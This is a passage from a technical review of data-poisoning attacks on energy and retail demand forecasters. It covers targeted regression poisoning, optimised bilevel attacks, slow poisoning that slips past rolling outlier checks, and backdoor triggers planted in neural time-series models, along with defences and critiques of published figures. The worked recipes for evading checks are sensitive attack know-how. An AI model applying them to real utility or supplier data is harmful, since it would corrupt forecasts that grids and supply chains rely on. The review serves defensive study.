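| 25 °C | 115 | 115 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 119 | −4 |
| 30 °C | 120 | 130 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 128 | +2 |

At 20 °C the two changes cancel out (0.2 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 0), and the forecast stays at 110. At 35 °C they add up, because subtracting load from a day with a negative weight raises the forecast. It rises by 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 12, from 125 to 137. The five loads still total 550, so comparing the total with a substation meter would not reveal the changes.

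The two altered days have residuals of size 2, while two of the honest days have residuals of size 4. An owner who deletes the two records with the largest residuals and refits will therefore throw away honest data and keep everything the attacker changed. The remaining loads of 90, 110 and 130 lie exactly on a line that rises by 2 per degree, so the 35 °C forecast goes up again, to 140. The loads at 15, 20 and 25 °C also lie exactly on a line, which is the true one, but nothing in the five records shows which line is right. To find out, the owner needs trusted reference data, such as a reading for a hot day from a meter the attacker couldn't reach.

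Each record in a real history has far less weight than in a set of five, but the ratios between the weights can be just as large. If the spread of temperatures is the same, a 30 °C record has four times the average weight in a forecast for 35 °C, however many records there are. An attacker who raises 5% of the records by a tenth, all of them at 30 °C, moves that forecast by about 2%, compared with 0.5% if the same changes were made to records chosen at random.

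In *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, Li, Lai and Cui solve a more general version of this problem. They derive a formula for the best single record to add when the attacker wants to change one chosen coefficient and the size of the alteration is limited. They also give a method for changing one coefficient while disturbing the others as little as possible. In a load model, the chosen coefficient might be the effect of temperature in July.

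### Alterations that leave the residuals unchanged

An attacker who knows the model's input columns can sometimes alter past records without changing the residuals. Suppose a distributor forecasts daily orders from the weekday, the season and a column that is 1 on public holidays and 0 on other days. Two years of data include 16 holidays, and a typical holiday brings orders for 1,000 cases. The attacker subtracts 300 cases from each holiday. When the distributor retrains, least squares lowers the holiday coefficient by exactly 300 and leaves every other coefficient unchanged.

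The attack lowers each holiday's record by 300, and the model's fitted value falls by the same amount, so every residual is the same as before the attack. On the next holiday, the model forecasts about 700 cases, but the shops order 1,000. The model's forecasts for ordinary days remain correct. The attacker changed 2.2% of the records by 30%, which would cause a shift of less than 1% under the *k* times *m* rule.

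In general, if the attacker adds *Xc* to the recorded loads, where *c* is any list of numbers with one entry per column of *X*, the fitted coefficients change by exactly *c* and the residuals do not change. False data injection attacks on grid monitoring use the same algebra.

With this method, the attacker must alter every record in which the chosen column is not zero. That is nearly the whole history for a temperature coefficient, but it may be only a handful of rows for a holiday, a promotion or a newly opened shop. Forecasts for rare conditions therefore take the fewest changes to corrupt, and the owner has few other records to compare the altered ones with.

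*Manipulating Supply Chain Demand Forecasting With Targeted Poisoning Attacks* is the closest published work to the holiday example, since its attacker also wants to move only one forecast. Its abstract doesn't identify a dataset, the attacker's knowledge, the share of records altered or the size of the shift, so it supports the general idea but gives a distributor no figures for planning. Moving only one forecast is also a somewhat idealised goal. In the five-day example, the alteration that adds 12 to the forecast at 35 °C also adds 8 at 30 °C and 4 at 25 °C. An attacker can change the target case alone only if the model has a separate column for it.

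### Searching for the most damaging alteration

With hundreds of columns and thousands of records, an attacker can't work out the best alteration by hand. The usual approach is to write the attack as an optimisation problem with two levels, one inside the other. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, state it as

$$\max_{D_p}\ W(D',\theta^{*})\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ L(D\cup D_p,\ \theta)$$

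The right-hand side is the victim's retraining. The victim unknowingly trains on the poisoned records *D*ₚ along with the honest records *D*, and chooses the parameters θ* that minimise the training error *L*. The left-hand side is the attacker's choice of poisoned records to maximise the resulting model's error *W* on a set of true records *D*′. For targeted poisoning, the attacker calculates *W* only for the conditions of interest.

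The problem is hard because each change to the poisoned records changes the model the victim will fit. Jagielski and colleagues solve it approximately using gradients, which measure how much *W* would change if a poisoned record changed slightly. Their program starts with a set of poisoned records and fits the model. It then adjusts each record in the direction that increases *W*, keeping it within an allowed range, and refits the model. It repeats these steps until *W* stops growing.

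To calculate the gradient, the program uses the chain rule:

$$\frac{dW}{dy_c}=\frac{d\theta^{*}}{dy_c}\cdot\frac{dW}{d\theta^{*}}$$

where *y*꜀ is the load in the poisoned record. The second factor is the effect of the parameters on the error, which is simple to calculate. The first is the effect of the record on the parameters, and it seems to require a new fit for every small change. Jagielski and colleagues avoid this with a standard piece of calculus. The victim's parameters minimise *L*, so the slope of *L* is zero there, and it must still be zero after the record moves and the victim refits. This condition produces a set of linear equations for the change in the parameters. For least squares and a changed load, the solution is (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*x*꜀, which also appears in the weight formula above.

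In the five-day example, suppose the attacker wants to maximise the squared error at 35 °C. With the true loads, the forecast is exact and every gradient is zero, so the gradients don't indicate how the program should change the loads. If the attacker first raises the 30 °C load by 1, the forecast becomes 125.8. The gradient is then 1.28 for the 30 °C load and −0.64 for the 10 °C load, so the program raises the 30 °C load and lowers the 10 °C load, as in the table. It would also raise the 25 °C load, whose gradient is 0.8, unless the attacker limits how many records the program may change.

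The records an attack starts from can affect its result a good deal. Jagielski and colleagues start with copies of genuine records and replace each outcome with a very different one. Moving the outcome to the far end of its range worked best in all but one of their comparisons. They also let the attack program change both the inputs and the outcome of each poisoned record, which usually did more damage than changing the inputs alone.

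They tested their attacks on models that predicted house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, using 1,400 records from each dataset. None of the three datasets concerns demand. The models were ordinary least squares and three variants that penalise large coefficients (ridge, lasso and elastic net), and poisoned records made up 4–20% of the training data. In the worst case, the mean squared error was 155.7 times that of the clean model. Since this measure squares the errors, the typical error grew about twelvefold. In the warfarin test with lasso, poisoning 20% of the data changed the median patient's predicted dose by 139%.

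These results assume an attacker who knows the training data, the inputs and the fitting method. The researchers also tested an attacker who has only a substitute dataset of the same kind. Attacks designed on the substitute data produced between about half and 1.8 times the error of the full-knowledge attacks, and most came close to matching them. A simpler attack needs only the averages and covariances of the data and some queries to the model. On the house-price data, it took about a tenth of a second instead of five to seven minutes, but it usually did less damage.

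The attack would be harder on a load history. Jagielski and colleagues add new records and choose all their inputs, but a load history has one row for each hour, so an attacker can't add a second row for the same hour. The attacker can change the load and perhaps the temperature in an existing row, but not the date or time. An order database is more exposed because new orders arrive all the time. A twelvefold error would also be obvious on the model's first day in use, and the owner would probably go back to the old model.

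An attacker who wants the poisoned model to stay in use has to accept doing less damage. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, build this trade-off into the attack by searching for poisoned records that raise the model's error but stay close to the honest data. They tested linear regression and neural networks on four datasets, one of them on household appliance energy. Defences that discard or give less weight to records with large residuals, such as Jagielski and colleagues' TRIM, often left the model less accurate than no defence at all. The same failure occurs in the five-day example when the owner deletes the 15 °C and 25 °C records.

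Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything except which defence the victim uses, which they describe as a worst case. They split the records at random to keep drift from creating differences between the training and test data. A utility trains on past records to forecast future demand, so drift would add to the errors of both the clean and the poisoned model. They argue that attackers may control a large share of the data, because one weakness in a widely used type of sensor gives access to many devices. This argument applies well to smart meters, since a utility often buys thousands of identical meters.

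### Optimised attacks on load and appliance data

Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, applied this kind of search to short-term load forecasting, using public data from a 2012 forecasting competition. The alterations had to get past an outlier detector. They began with linear regression and derived a formula that estimates the new coefficients after each round of poisoning without refitting the model. They then combined a line search, which finds how far to move in a given direction, with simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. They also used their solution for the regression model to construct attacks on other models, including neural networks.

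Agah and colleagues report that Liang's team altered the loads, then the temperatures, then both, and that all three attacks worked despite the detector. The temperature attack would suit an intruder at a weather vendor, who has no access to the load records. Altered temperatures are harder to analyse than altered loads because the simple weight formula no longer applies. They change *X* as well as the answers, and a load model may also use the temperature's square and cube.

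The search seems to require the training data and the regression formula, which only a well-placed insider would normally have. The attack's reuse against neural networks suggests the attacker may not need to know the victim's exact model. However, the paper's abstract gives neither the share of records altered nor the resulting error, so nobody can compare the attack with random alteration from the abstract alone. If the attack had to raise 30% of the records by 20% to move forecasts by 6%, the optimisation would only have helped the attacker evade the outlier detector.

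In *Bi-level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data*, Billah, Anwar and colleagues (2021) report a much larger figure, finding that poisoning 10% of the training data can change a prediction of household energy use by up to 287%. The data come from one low-energy house, with appliance consumption recorded every ten minutes alongside room temperatures, humidity and weather. The attack is "bi-level" because it happens at two points. The attacker falsifies sensor readings on their way to the server, using the false data injection algebra described above, and then poisons the training data with Jagielski and colleagues' method. Billah and colleagues describe attackers with full knowledge and attackers with only substitute data, but do not say which kind produced the 287% figure.

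That figure is weak evidence. It describes a single reading of 580 Wh, which the clean model predicted as 579.96 Wh. Few forecasts are that accurate, so the reading is unlikely to be typical. A 287% increase would also bring the prediction to about 2,250 Wh in ten minutes, an average of 13.5 kW from one house's appliances, and a simple upper limit on forecasts would reject it.

The numbers also follow a suspicious pattern. Billah and colleagues list the change in the prediction at each poisoning rate from 1% to 10% for three regression models. For all three, every entry from 5% upwards equals the entry four points lower plus the entry for 4%, to within 0.01 percentage points. With lasso, for example, the change is 51.62% at a rate of 2% and 118.17% at 4%. These add up to 169.79%, the figure listed for 6%, and adding 118.17% again gives the 287.96% listed for 10%. Separate experiments are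 unlikely to produce such sums for all three models, so the figures above 4% look extrapolated. The entries for 4% range from 95% to 118%, but they still describe the same single reading.

*Integrating Data Intrusion Defense Strategy in PV Power Forecasting* concerns solar output, supply rather than demand. It describes a poisoning method that degrades short-term solar forecasts even when the owner screens the data for outliers, as Liang's team found for load. A utility that subtracts estimated rooftop solar from its load forecast could carry such an error into the result.

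### Decision trees, neural networks and transport

Many companies forecast demand with decision trees, usually hundreds of them combined. A regression tree sorts records into groups using a series of tests, such as whether the temperature was above 28 °C and whether the day was a weekday. Its forecast is the average load of the records in the matching group. If a group holds 50 hot weekday afternoons and an attacker lowers ten of them by 20%, the forecast for that group falls by about 4%. Forecasts from the other groups stay the same unless the altered loads also change the tests. The *k* times *m* rule applies within each group, and small groups are the easiest to corrupt.

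Gradient methods do not suit trees, because a small change in one record can abruptly change a question in the tree and regroup many other records. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) presents what it describes as the first poisoning attack designed around the way a tree learns. The attack estimates the damage from poisoning each record by retraining only the part of the tree that the record affects, starting with the records that take the least computation to test. The paper also discusses extending the attack to combinations of trees. The attacker is assumed to know the learning algorithm fully and poisons the data with incorrect labels. Nobody seems to have published a similar attack on a tree-based demand forecaster in 2025 or 2026, which leaves a gap in the evidence about a very common type of model.

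Recent research on neural networks mostly examines problems related to poisoned demand forecasting rather than the problem itself. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) poisons the load data used to train neural networks that choose generator outputs, a scheduling step that comes after the forecast. The attacker keeps each change within a limit to avoid attention and tries to make the network recommend more generation than the grid needs. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) studies neural forecasters, but it trains them on a history that it assumes to be "attack-free" and lets the attacker alter only the live inputs.

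For logistics, the nearest recent work is on road transport. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) examines learning models in intelligent transportation systems, such as those that use traffic data. The attacker first chooses a complete target model that serves the attack's purpose, then searches for changes to the training data that bring the victim's model close to it. In the five-day example, the attacker would choose a line that rises by 1.8 per degree, then find the two altered loads that produce it.

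That paper also covers models whose parameters do not respond smoothly to changes in the data, for which the ordinary gradient does not exist. It requires only that a small change in the data moves the fitted parameters by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This extends the mathematics of poisoning to more kinds of model, but it does not show how far an attacker could move a carrier's volume forecast. No published experiment seems to have poisoned parcel counts or depot volumes.

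## Slow poisoning across many retrainings, and how often to retrain

Slow poisoning spreads altered records over several retrainings, in steps small enough to pass the owner's checks each time. If the owner retrains every week, the attacker gets a new chance every week instead of the single chance that one batch offers, and each attempt starts from the model as the previous one left it. The attack works best when the owner compares new records with the current model's forecast, because earlier false records have already moved that forecast.

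### Four false weeks

Suppose true demand is 100 units every week. The forecast is the mean of the last four recorded weeks, and a check rejects any value more than 10% above or below the current forecast. Each week, the attacker reports a value 10% above the forecast.

| Week | Current forecast | False value | Forecast after retraining | Fixed check against a trusted level of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
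| 1 | 100 | 110 | 102.5 | Accepts |
| 2 | 102.5 | 112.8 | 105.7 | Rejects |
| 3 | 105.7 | 116.3 | 109.8 | Rejects |
| 4 | 109.8 | 120.7 | 114.9 | Rejects |

The rolling check accepts all four values. If the attacker continues, the forecast passes 200 after 19 retrainings. A fixed check, which compares every value with the trusted level of 100, rejects the second false value. The attacker could still report 110 every week, but the forecast would never go above 110.

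The rolling check eventually rejects true readings. After the fourth retraining, a true reading of 100 is 13% below the forecast and fails the check. If the attacker stops at that point and the owner discards rejected values, the forecast stays at 114.9 until someone overrides the check. The baseline rules in New England and Indiana had a similar effect, because they excluded the days that would have corrected the estimate.

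A tighter check slows the attack but also rejects more genuine data. If true demand varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 5%, a 10% limit rejects about one genuine value in 20. A 5% limit would roughly halve the long-run speed of the attack, from 3.9% to 2% a week, but would reject about one genuine value in three.

### The boiling frog attack

The best-known experiments on slow poisoning come from network security. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) called the strategy "Boiling Frog", after the story of a frog that stays in a pot because the water heats up slowly. *Antidote* (2009), the same team's full study, also developed a defence. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the results in detail.

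The attack targeted an anomaly detector, which learns what normal data looks like and raises an alarm when new data differs from it. It monitored traffic on Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 sites. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic across the network's links, and it flagged traffic that didn't fit them. Each week, it was retrained on the previous week's traffic, excluding any period the old detector had flagged. As in the four-week example, the old model determined which data the new one could learn from.

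The attacker wanted to flood one route with traffic without setting off the alarm. In the weeks before the flood, they sent extra traffic along that route, adding the most when traffic was already heavy. The detector gradually learned to treat large swings on the route as normal. Because the extra traffic was real, the attacker was staging behaviour rather than falsifying records.

Nelson tested four schedules, in which average traffic on the attacked links grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. After three weeks it missed 50% under the 5% schedule and more than 70% under the 15% schedule. Under the 2% schedule, it missed more than half after ten weeks. An attacker with only one week to poison the data had to increase traffic by about 18% to reach a miss rate of 50%. Three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so the slow attacker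 ends up adding nearly as much traffic but never raises it by more than 5% in a week.

The weekly filter gave little protection. Under the three slower schedules, it discarded only about 5% of the added traffic. Under the 15% schedule, it discarded much more at first, but within about a month the detector had trained on so much bad data that the rejection rate also fell to about 5%.

The *Antidote* defence uses a version of PCA that is less sensitive to extreme values. Under the 1% and 2% schedules, it still missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks. Under the faster schedules, its miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell, because the detector discarded more and more of the added traffic.

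These multi-week tests used simulated traffic whose underlying pattern never changed. Six months of real Abilene data varied so much from week to week that the ordinary detector often performed badly even without an attack. Nelson argues that a detector that fails on the steadier simulated traffic would probably fail under realistic conditions too. That is reasonable for the ordinary detector, but the easy conditions also weaken the evidence for the defence, because the tests never required it to distinguish poisoning from real change.

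Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found the opposite for a neural network that detects attacks on industrial equipment and keeps training on new data. On a public dataset from a water-treatment test plant, it resisted poisoning for all ten attacks they tried. Readings from physical equipment may be harder to fake than network traffic, since a false reading from one sensor has to agree with the others. A load history has some of this protection if the owner compares meters with one another, but a single product's sales history has very little.

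Published tests of slow poisoning on energy or logistics forecasters seem scarce. The network results show that slow poisoning can work against a model that filters its own training data, but their growth rates and miss rates don't transfer to a load forecast.

### How much history the model keeps

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast slow poisoning can move a very simple model. The model is the average of its training points, and it accepts only new points within a fixed distance of that average. The attacker knows the model and can add points but can't change old ones. When each point is a single number, this is almost the same as the four-week example. The main difference is that the example's tolerance is a percentage, so it widens as the forecast rises, which speeds up the attack.

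They measure the shift *D* in units of the tolerance. If the tolerance is 10 units either side, a shift from 100 to 110 is *D* = 1. Suppose the model starts with *n* honest points and the attacker adds *i* false ones. If the owner keeps all the history, then

$$D\le\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Each false point moves the average less than the one before, because the average covers more points. To move the average by one tolerance, the attacker needs at least 1.7 false points for each original honest one. To move it by three tolerances, the attacker needs at least 19 for each honest one.

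If the owner keeps only *n* points and drops an old one whenever a new one arrives, the shift under the best attack is

$$D=\frac{i}{n}$$

so three tolerances take only three false points for each point in the window. Kloft and Laskov prove this for a model that removes an average point each time, and argue that dropping the oldest point is no safer.

Keeping more history also makes a model slower to follow real change. The table compares four lengths of history, all with the 10% rolling check and weekly retraining. The middle column shows the forecast after a year of false values, each 10% above the current forecast, while true demand stays at 100. In the last column, there is no attacker and true demand rises permanently to 110 at the start of the year.

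| History used | After a year of slow poisoning | A year after a real rise to 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Last 4 weeks | More than 700 | 110 |
| Last 52 weeks | 118 | 110 |
| Last 104 weeks | 107 | 105 |
| All history, starting with 104 weeks | 104 | 103 |

Someone would notice a forecast of 700 when true demand was 100. The other rows are more realistic, but none of them both follows real changes in demand well and limits the attacker well. With 52 weeks of history, the model follows the real rise completely but lets the attacker add 18%. With all the history, it limits the attacker to 4%, but its forecast is still 7 units too low a year after demand changed. Nelson makes the same criticism of his own early theoretical work on models that never discard data. Such models are hard to poison, but they also adapt less and less as data accumulates.

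A long history gives less protection if only a few of its records are relevant to the forecast. The benchmark load model's July forecasts, for instance, were based on only two Julys, and a holiday coefficient may depend on a handful of days. For such forecasts, *n* in the formulas is the number of relevant records, which can be small even when the full history has thousands of rows.

The attacker's share of the new data also matters. Kloft and Laskov show that if a fraction ν of new points is false and the model accepts all the honest ones, the expected shift levels off at

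$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

tolerances, however long the attack lasts. With a tolerance of 10 units and a true level of 100, an attacker who supplies a quarter of the points can move the average only to about 103.3. One who supplies half can move it to 110, and one who supplies nine tenths can move it to 190. This is a good reason to limit how much of the training data any one source provides. It doesn't help against an intruder who controls the whole load history, since ν is then 1 and the shift has no limit.

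### How often to retrain

Owners usually choose a retraining interval to balance accuracy against computing cost. Zanotti tested ten global models on the Walmart and online retail data described earlier. The schedules ranged from weekly retraining to none during a 364-day test on the daily Walmart data, and from weekly to yearly retraining on the weekly online retail data. Each retraining used all the history up to that date.

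Retraining less often barely affected the accuracy of the central forecasts. Even with no retraining for a year, the error rose by less than 5% for nearly all the models, the exception being CatBoost, a decision-tree method. On the online retail data, less frequent retraining often improved accuracy. The models still received recent sales as inputs between retrainings, which probably helped them follow demand with old parameters.

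Forecasts of the range of likely demand were more sensitive to the retraining interval. On the Walmart data they steadily worsened as the interval grew, though by no more than 5–6%. On the online retail data they improved until the interval reached about four weeks, then worsened. Retailers use these ranges to set safety stock, so a company that relies on them has a reason to retrain more often than one that needs only a central forecast.

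Monthly retraining often cut computing time by about 75% compared with weekly retraining, although neural networks saved much less on the daily data. Zanotti estimates that computing for a retailer of roughly Walmart's size would cost an average of about $750,000 with weekly retraining on daily data and $250,000 with no retraining. *The retraining frequency* study recommends retraining about once a month as a reasonable compromise when the ranges matter, and allows less frequent retraining when they don't. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) extends the cost comparison to forecasts that combine several global models.

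*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) also examined stability, meaning how much the forecast for a given date changes as new data arrives. It added 4,227 daily series from finance, industry and other fields. Less frequent retraining preserved stability and often improved it.

This research shows that many retailers could retrain less often with little loss of accuracy, provided demand is fairly stable, as it was in both retail datasets. The research did not test any attacks, and the result may not hold for a utility whose customers are quickly installing heat pumps or solar panels.

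One can infer some of the effect on security from the theory. In Nelson's analysis of a model that keeps all its history, the number of false records *M* needed to move the average by a distance *D* is at least

$$M\ge N\left(1-\frac{D}{RT}\right)^{-T}-N$$

where *N* is the number of honest records at the start, *R* the tolerance and *T* the number of retrainings during the attack. To move the average by half the tolerance, an attacker needs at least *N* false records with one retraining, 0.67*N* with 12 and 0.65*N* with 52. Going from weekly to monthly retraining would therefore make almost no difference to this attacker.

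The retraining interval matters more when the history is short. In the four-week example, weekly retraining lets the forecast reach about 156 after 12 weeks. Retraining every four weeks limits it to 133, because the forecast used by the check stays fixed between retrainings. But if a model retrains every quarter on only the last four weeks of data, the attacker would need to poison only the last four weeks of every 13. An owner who retrains rarely should therefore train on data from the whole interval.

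Less frequent retraining also leaves more time to examine each batch, and stable forecasts should make an unexplained change in the new model easier to see. But a poisoned model stays in use longer unless the owner detects the poisoning and withdraws the model.

Zanotti suggests a third option, which is to retrain only when forecast errors exceed a threshold. This avoids unnecessary computing, but it gives an attacker some control over the timing, because falsified readings can also trigger a retraining.

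### Full refits and incremental updates

In a full refit, the owner fits the model from scratch on the whole chosen history. In an incremental update, the owner starts from the existing parameters and adjusts them to the latest data. For a simple average, the update is

$$\text{new forecast}=\text{old forecast}+\frac{\text{new value}-\text{old forecast}}{n}$$

With *n* = 4, a new value has a weight of a quarter, as in the four-week example. After four more updates, it still has about 32% of its original influence, whereas a four-week window would have dropped it.

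The difference between full refits and incremental updates matters most once the owner has found the false records. A full refit on corrected data removes their direct effect. Correcting the database doesn't fix an incrementally updated model, because the false values have already changed its parameters. The owner has to go back to a model saved before the attack and repeat every later update on corrected data.

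Incremental updates may also allow another kind of attack. *Accumulative poisoning attacks on realtime data* studies models that learn from live data streams, such as those used in recommendation systems. It describes a preparatory phase that makes a later batch, even a clean one, much more harmful. A check of only the latest batch could miss the cause. The study doesn't test demand forecasting, but it is a reason to do full refits where computing capacity allows, or at least to compare the updated model with a full refit from time to time.

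### Fixed references and real drift

The main objection to a fixed reference is that it rejects real change. Suppose true demand starts at 100 and grows steadily by 12% a year. A check that accepts readings within 10% of 100 starts rejecting correct readings after about ten months. If the owner discards them, the model is not trained on the continued growth and its forecasts fall further below demand, which could be as dangerous for a utility as an attack.

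One way around this is to have the rolling check reject sudden errors automatically, while a breach of the fixed limit alerts a person, who decides whether the change is real. In the four-week example, the alert would come in the second week. These reviews take staff time, so a company with thousands of product histories would have to reserve them for large or unusual changes.

The owner can also update the reference, but only using evidence from outside the data being checked. A utility could raise its reference after comparing customer readings with a separately secured substation meter, and a distributor could use delivery notes and paid invoices. This fails if attackers stage real changes in demand, because the substation meter would record those too.

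A reference can also include expected growth. If the utility expects demand to rise by 1% a month, it can raise the centre of the allowed range at the same rate. True growth then passes the check, but so does false growth at that rate. If real demand stays flat, an attacker can raise the readings by about 12% over the year, on top of the original tolerance.

Another safeguard is to stop learning when the model rejects too many honest points, which Kloft and Laskov find greatly reduces what an attacker can achieve. In demand forecasting, a sudden rise in rejected readings could be a reason to pause retraining and investigate. This check would miss an attacker who replaces every reading, because there would be no honest readings to reject. Real drift can also increase rejections, so a pause is only a reason to look for other evidence.

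Automatic drift detectors are an obvious next step, but an attacker may target them too. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies such attacks on detectors of drift in malware data.

Statistics alone can't fully resolve the objection. Suppose recorded orders at a depot rise by 1% a week for six months. The cause could be a new housing estate filling up or an attacker adding false orders. The records could be identical in both cases, so a check that uses only those records couldn't tell them apart. The owner needs trusted reference data to do that, and how often it arrives determines how long an attack can continue. In the four-week example, an owner who relied on the rolling check and compared the records with a trusted source once a quarter could find that the forecast had reached 162 by the first comparison.

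## Hidden triggers in neural forecasters, and the tests that look for them

Slow poisoning distorts a model's everyday forecasts, so an owner who compares them with trusted demand data should eventually notice. A backdoor is much harder to notice because the model forecasts normally until the trigger appears in its recent input. Published research on these backdoors dates from 2024 and concerns neural networks that forecast many channels at once, such as readings from hundreds of road sensors or electricity meters.

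### Writing the trigger and the answer into the history

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, describe what they believe is the first backdoor attack on this kind of model. The attacker picks some channels and some moments in the training history. At each moment, the attacker overwrites a few readings with the trigger and the readings after it with a target pattern, the shape the attacker wants the model to forecast later. There are no separate labels to change, because the readings after the trigger are the correct answers for the training windows whose history contains it. The model learns to link the trigger to the target pattern as it would learn any other regularity in demand.

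Suppose a meter's readings have a standard deviation of 50 MW and the last unaltered reading is 500 MW. BackTime keeps the trigger within 0.2 standard deviations (10 MW) of that reading and the pattern within 0.4 (20 MW). The attacker could write 495, 506, 493 and 506 as the trigger, then 505, 510, 515, 520, 515, 510 and 505 as the pattern. All of these are ordinary values for this meter. But if the attacker later places the trigger in the live data just before demand drops to 400 MW, the model forecasts a small rise, which is more than 100 MW too high.

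Because training windows overlap, a single false reading enters *L* + *H* of them, where *L* is the number of steps of history and *H* the number of steps of forecast. Each further altered step next to it adds one more window. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, give the total for *k* altered steps as

$$L+H+k-1$$

which is 35 when the history, the forecast and the alteration are 12 steps each. BackTime's trigger and pattern together take up 11 steps, so they enter 34 windows. In only seven of those windows does the history contain the whole trigger while the forecast period contains at least part of the pattern. Those seven teach the link, and the other 27 expose the model to altered data without teaching it the complete link.

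Most later studies keep BackTime's settings of 12 steps of history, 12 steps of forecast, a 4-step trigger and a 7-step pattern. The attacker poisons 30% of the channels, with alterations beginning at 3% of the time steps. The 3% figure understates the size of the attack because each starting point leads to 11 altered steps. If the alterations don't overlap, the attacker rewrites about a third of every poisoned channel and a tenth of the whole dataset. Lin and colleagues report that the attack still works with half as many starting points.

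The attacker uses a surrogate model to choose the moments to poison and to design the trigger. BackTime poisons the moments that a clean surrogate forecasts worst, because a test showed that these are the easiest to corrupt. A second neural network then generates a trigger for each moment from the readings just before it. The attacker alternates between training this network and training the surrogate, which approximately solves the two-level problem described earlier. A penalty makes the trigger's ups and downs cancel out, so that it resembles ordinary noise.

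Lin and colleagues tested BackTime on three traffic datasets, a weather dataset and a dataset of electricity transformer readings. The largest traffic dataset, PEMS03, holds five-minute vehicle counts from 358 road sensors in California. Averaged over three neural forecasters, the gap between the forecast and the attacker's pattern fell from 35.6 vehicles for clean models to 17.5 for poisoned models given the trigger. The error on clean inputs rose from 17.3 to 18.2, an increase that an owner could easily attribute to drift.

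A random trigger did surprisingly well in the same test, reducing the gap to 22.0. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from repeatedly planting a pattern after a fixed, arbitrary trigger, without optimising that trigger, so an attacker with modest skills could probably do much of the damage.

### Placing the trigger at forecast time

After poisoning the training history, the attacker must also insert the trigger into the model's live input, just before the forecast they want to change. Lin and colleagues point out that the attacker has to compute this trigger from data available at that moment, since altering a reading has no useful effect once the forecasting system has received it.

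An intruder in a utility's meter-collection system could both plant a backdoor and trigger it, because the live readings are later used as training data. A contractor who edited the stored history once and then lost access could not trigger the backdoor. Protecting the live feed therefore defends against backdoors even when the history is already poisoned.

An attacker with access to the live feed could also mislead a clean model directly, without poisoning, as Chen and colleagues did with temperatures. Obioma and colleagues measured how much the poisoning adds. They count a triggered forecast as a success for the attacker if it is closer to the target pattern than to what actually happened. They subtract the same model's success rate without the trigger and call the difference the implanted effect. For BackTime, averaged over five datasets and six types of neural network, the success rate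 was 79.5% with the trigger and 15.1% without it, an implanted effect of 64.4 percentage points. The same triggers had an effect of 11.5 points on models trained on clean data, so most of BackTime's effect comes from the poisoning.

### Longer forecasts, delayed patterns and other variants

A twelve-step forecast of hourly data covers only half a day, and a grid operator scheduling generators for tomorrow needs to look further ahead. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the attack to forecasts of 96 to 720 steps, where a short trigger has less influence and the altered data are a smaller part of what the model learns from.

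BadTime spreads the trigger over several channels related to the one under attack. It estimates how far each channel leads the attacked one and times that channel's part of the trigger to match. If temperature affects electricity demand a few hours later, part of the trigger can go into the temperature readings a few hours before the forecast begins. Someone who examines only the load series would miss that part. BadTime also poisons some training windows in which demand already resembled the target pattern and others in which it looked very different, so the trigger is the only thing they have in common.

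Across 42 pairings of dataset and model, all forecasting 96 steps, the average gap between the forecast and the attacker's target pattern was 0.288 in standardised units with BadTime, 0.673 with BackTime and about 0.725 for clean models. BackTime therefore hardly worked at this length. Models poisoned with BadTime had an error on clean inputs only 0.7% higher than that of clean models. In a test at 720 steps on electricity transformer data, the gap was 0.505 with BadTime, 0.857 with BackTime and 0.960 for a clean model.

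These results depend on an attacker who can change the training procedure as well as the data. Xiang and colleagues assume that the victim sends its data to an outside training service that the attacker controls, and BadTime gives the few poisoned windows extra weight during training. The results are therefore relevant to a company that outsources its training, but they overstate the threat to a utility that trains its own models on falsified records. Federated learning also gives an attacker influence over training, because each site fits its own parameters and sends them to the server.

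In BackTime, the pattern starts right after the trigger in every poisoned channel. TDBA, the attack in *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), can delay the pattern by a different amount in each channel, and it encodes the delay in the shape of the trigger. The researchers imagine an attacker who wants false congestion forecasts for a main road one hour ahead, for the detours half an hour ahead, and for the streets around metro stations two and a half hours ahead. Their tests cover much shorter delays. With a 7-step pattern in a 12-step forecast, the pattern can start at most five steps late, which is 25 minutes on the traffic data.

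Liu and colleagues report that their attack produced forecasts closer to the delayed pattern than BackTime's on all five of their datasets. The best result was on weather data, where the gap was 3.5, compared with 23.2 for BackTime. However, Obioma and colleagues measured TDBA's implanted effect at only 0.185, while its triggers had an effect of 0.207 on models that had never seen poisoned data, so by this measure the poisoning added nothing to the trigger's power. Poisoning did shift the models towards the pattern in general. Without any trigger, poisoned models produced forecasts closer to the pattern than to the truth 35.5% of the time, compared with about 28% for clean models.

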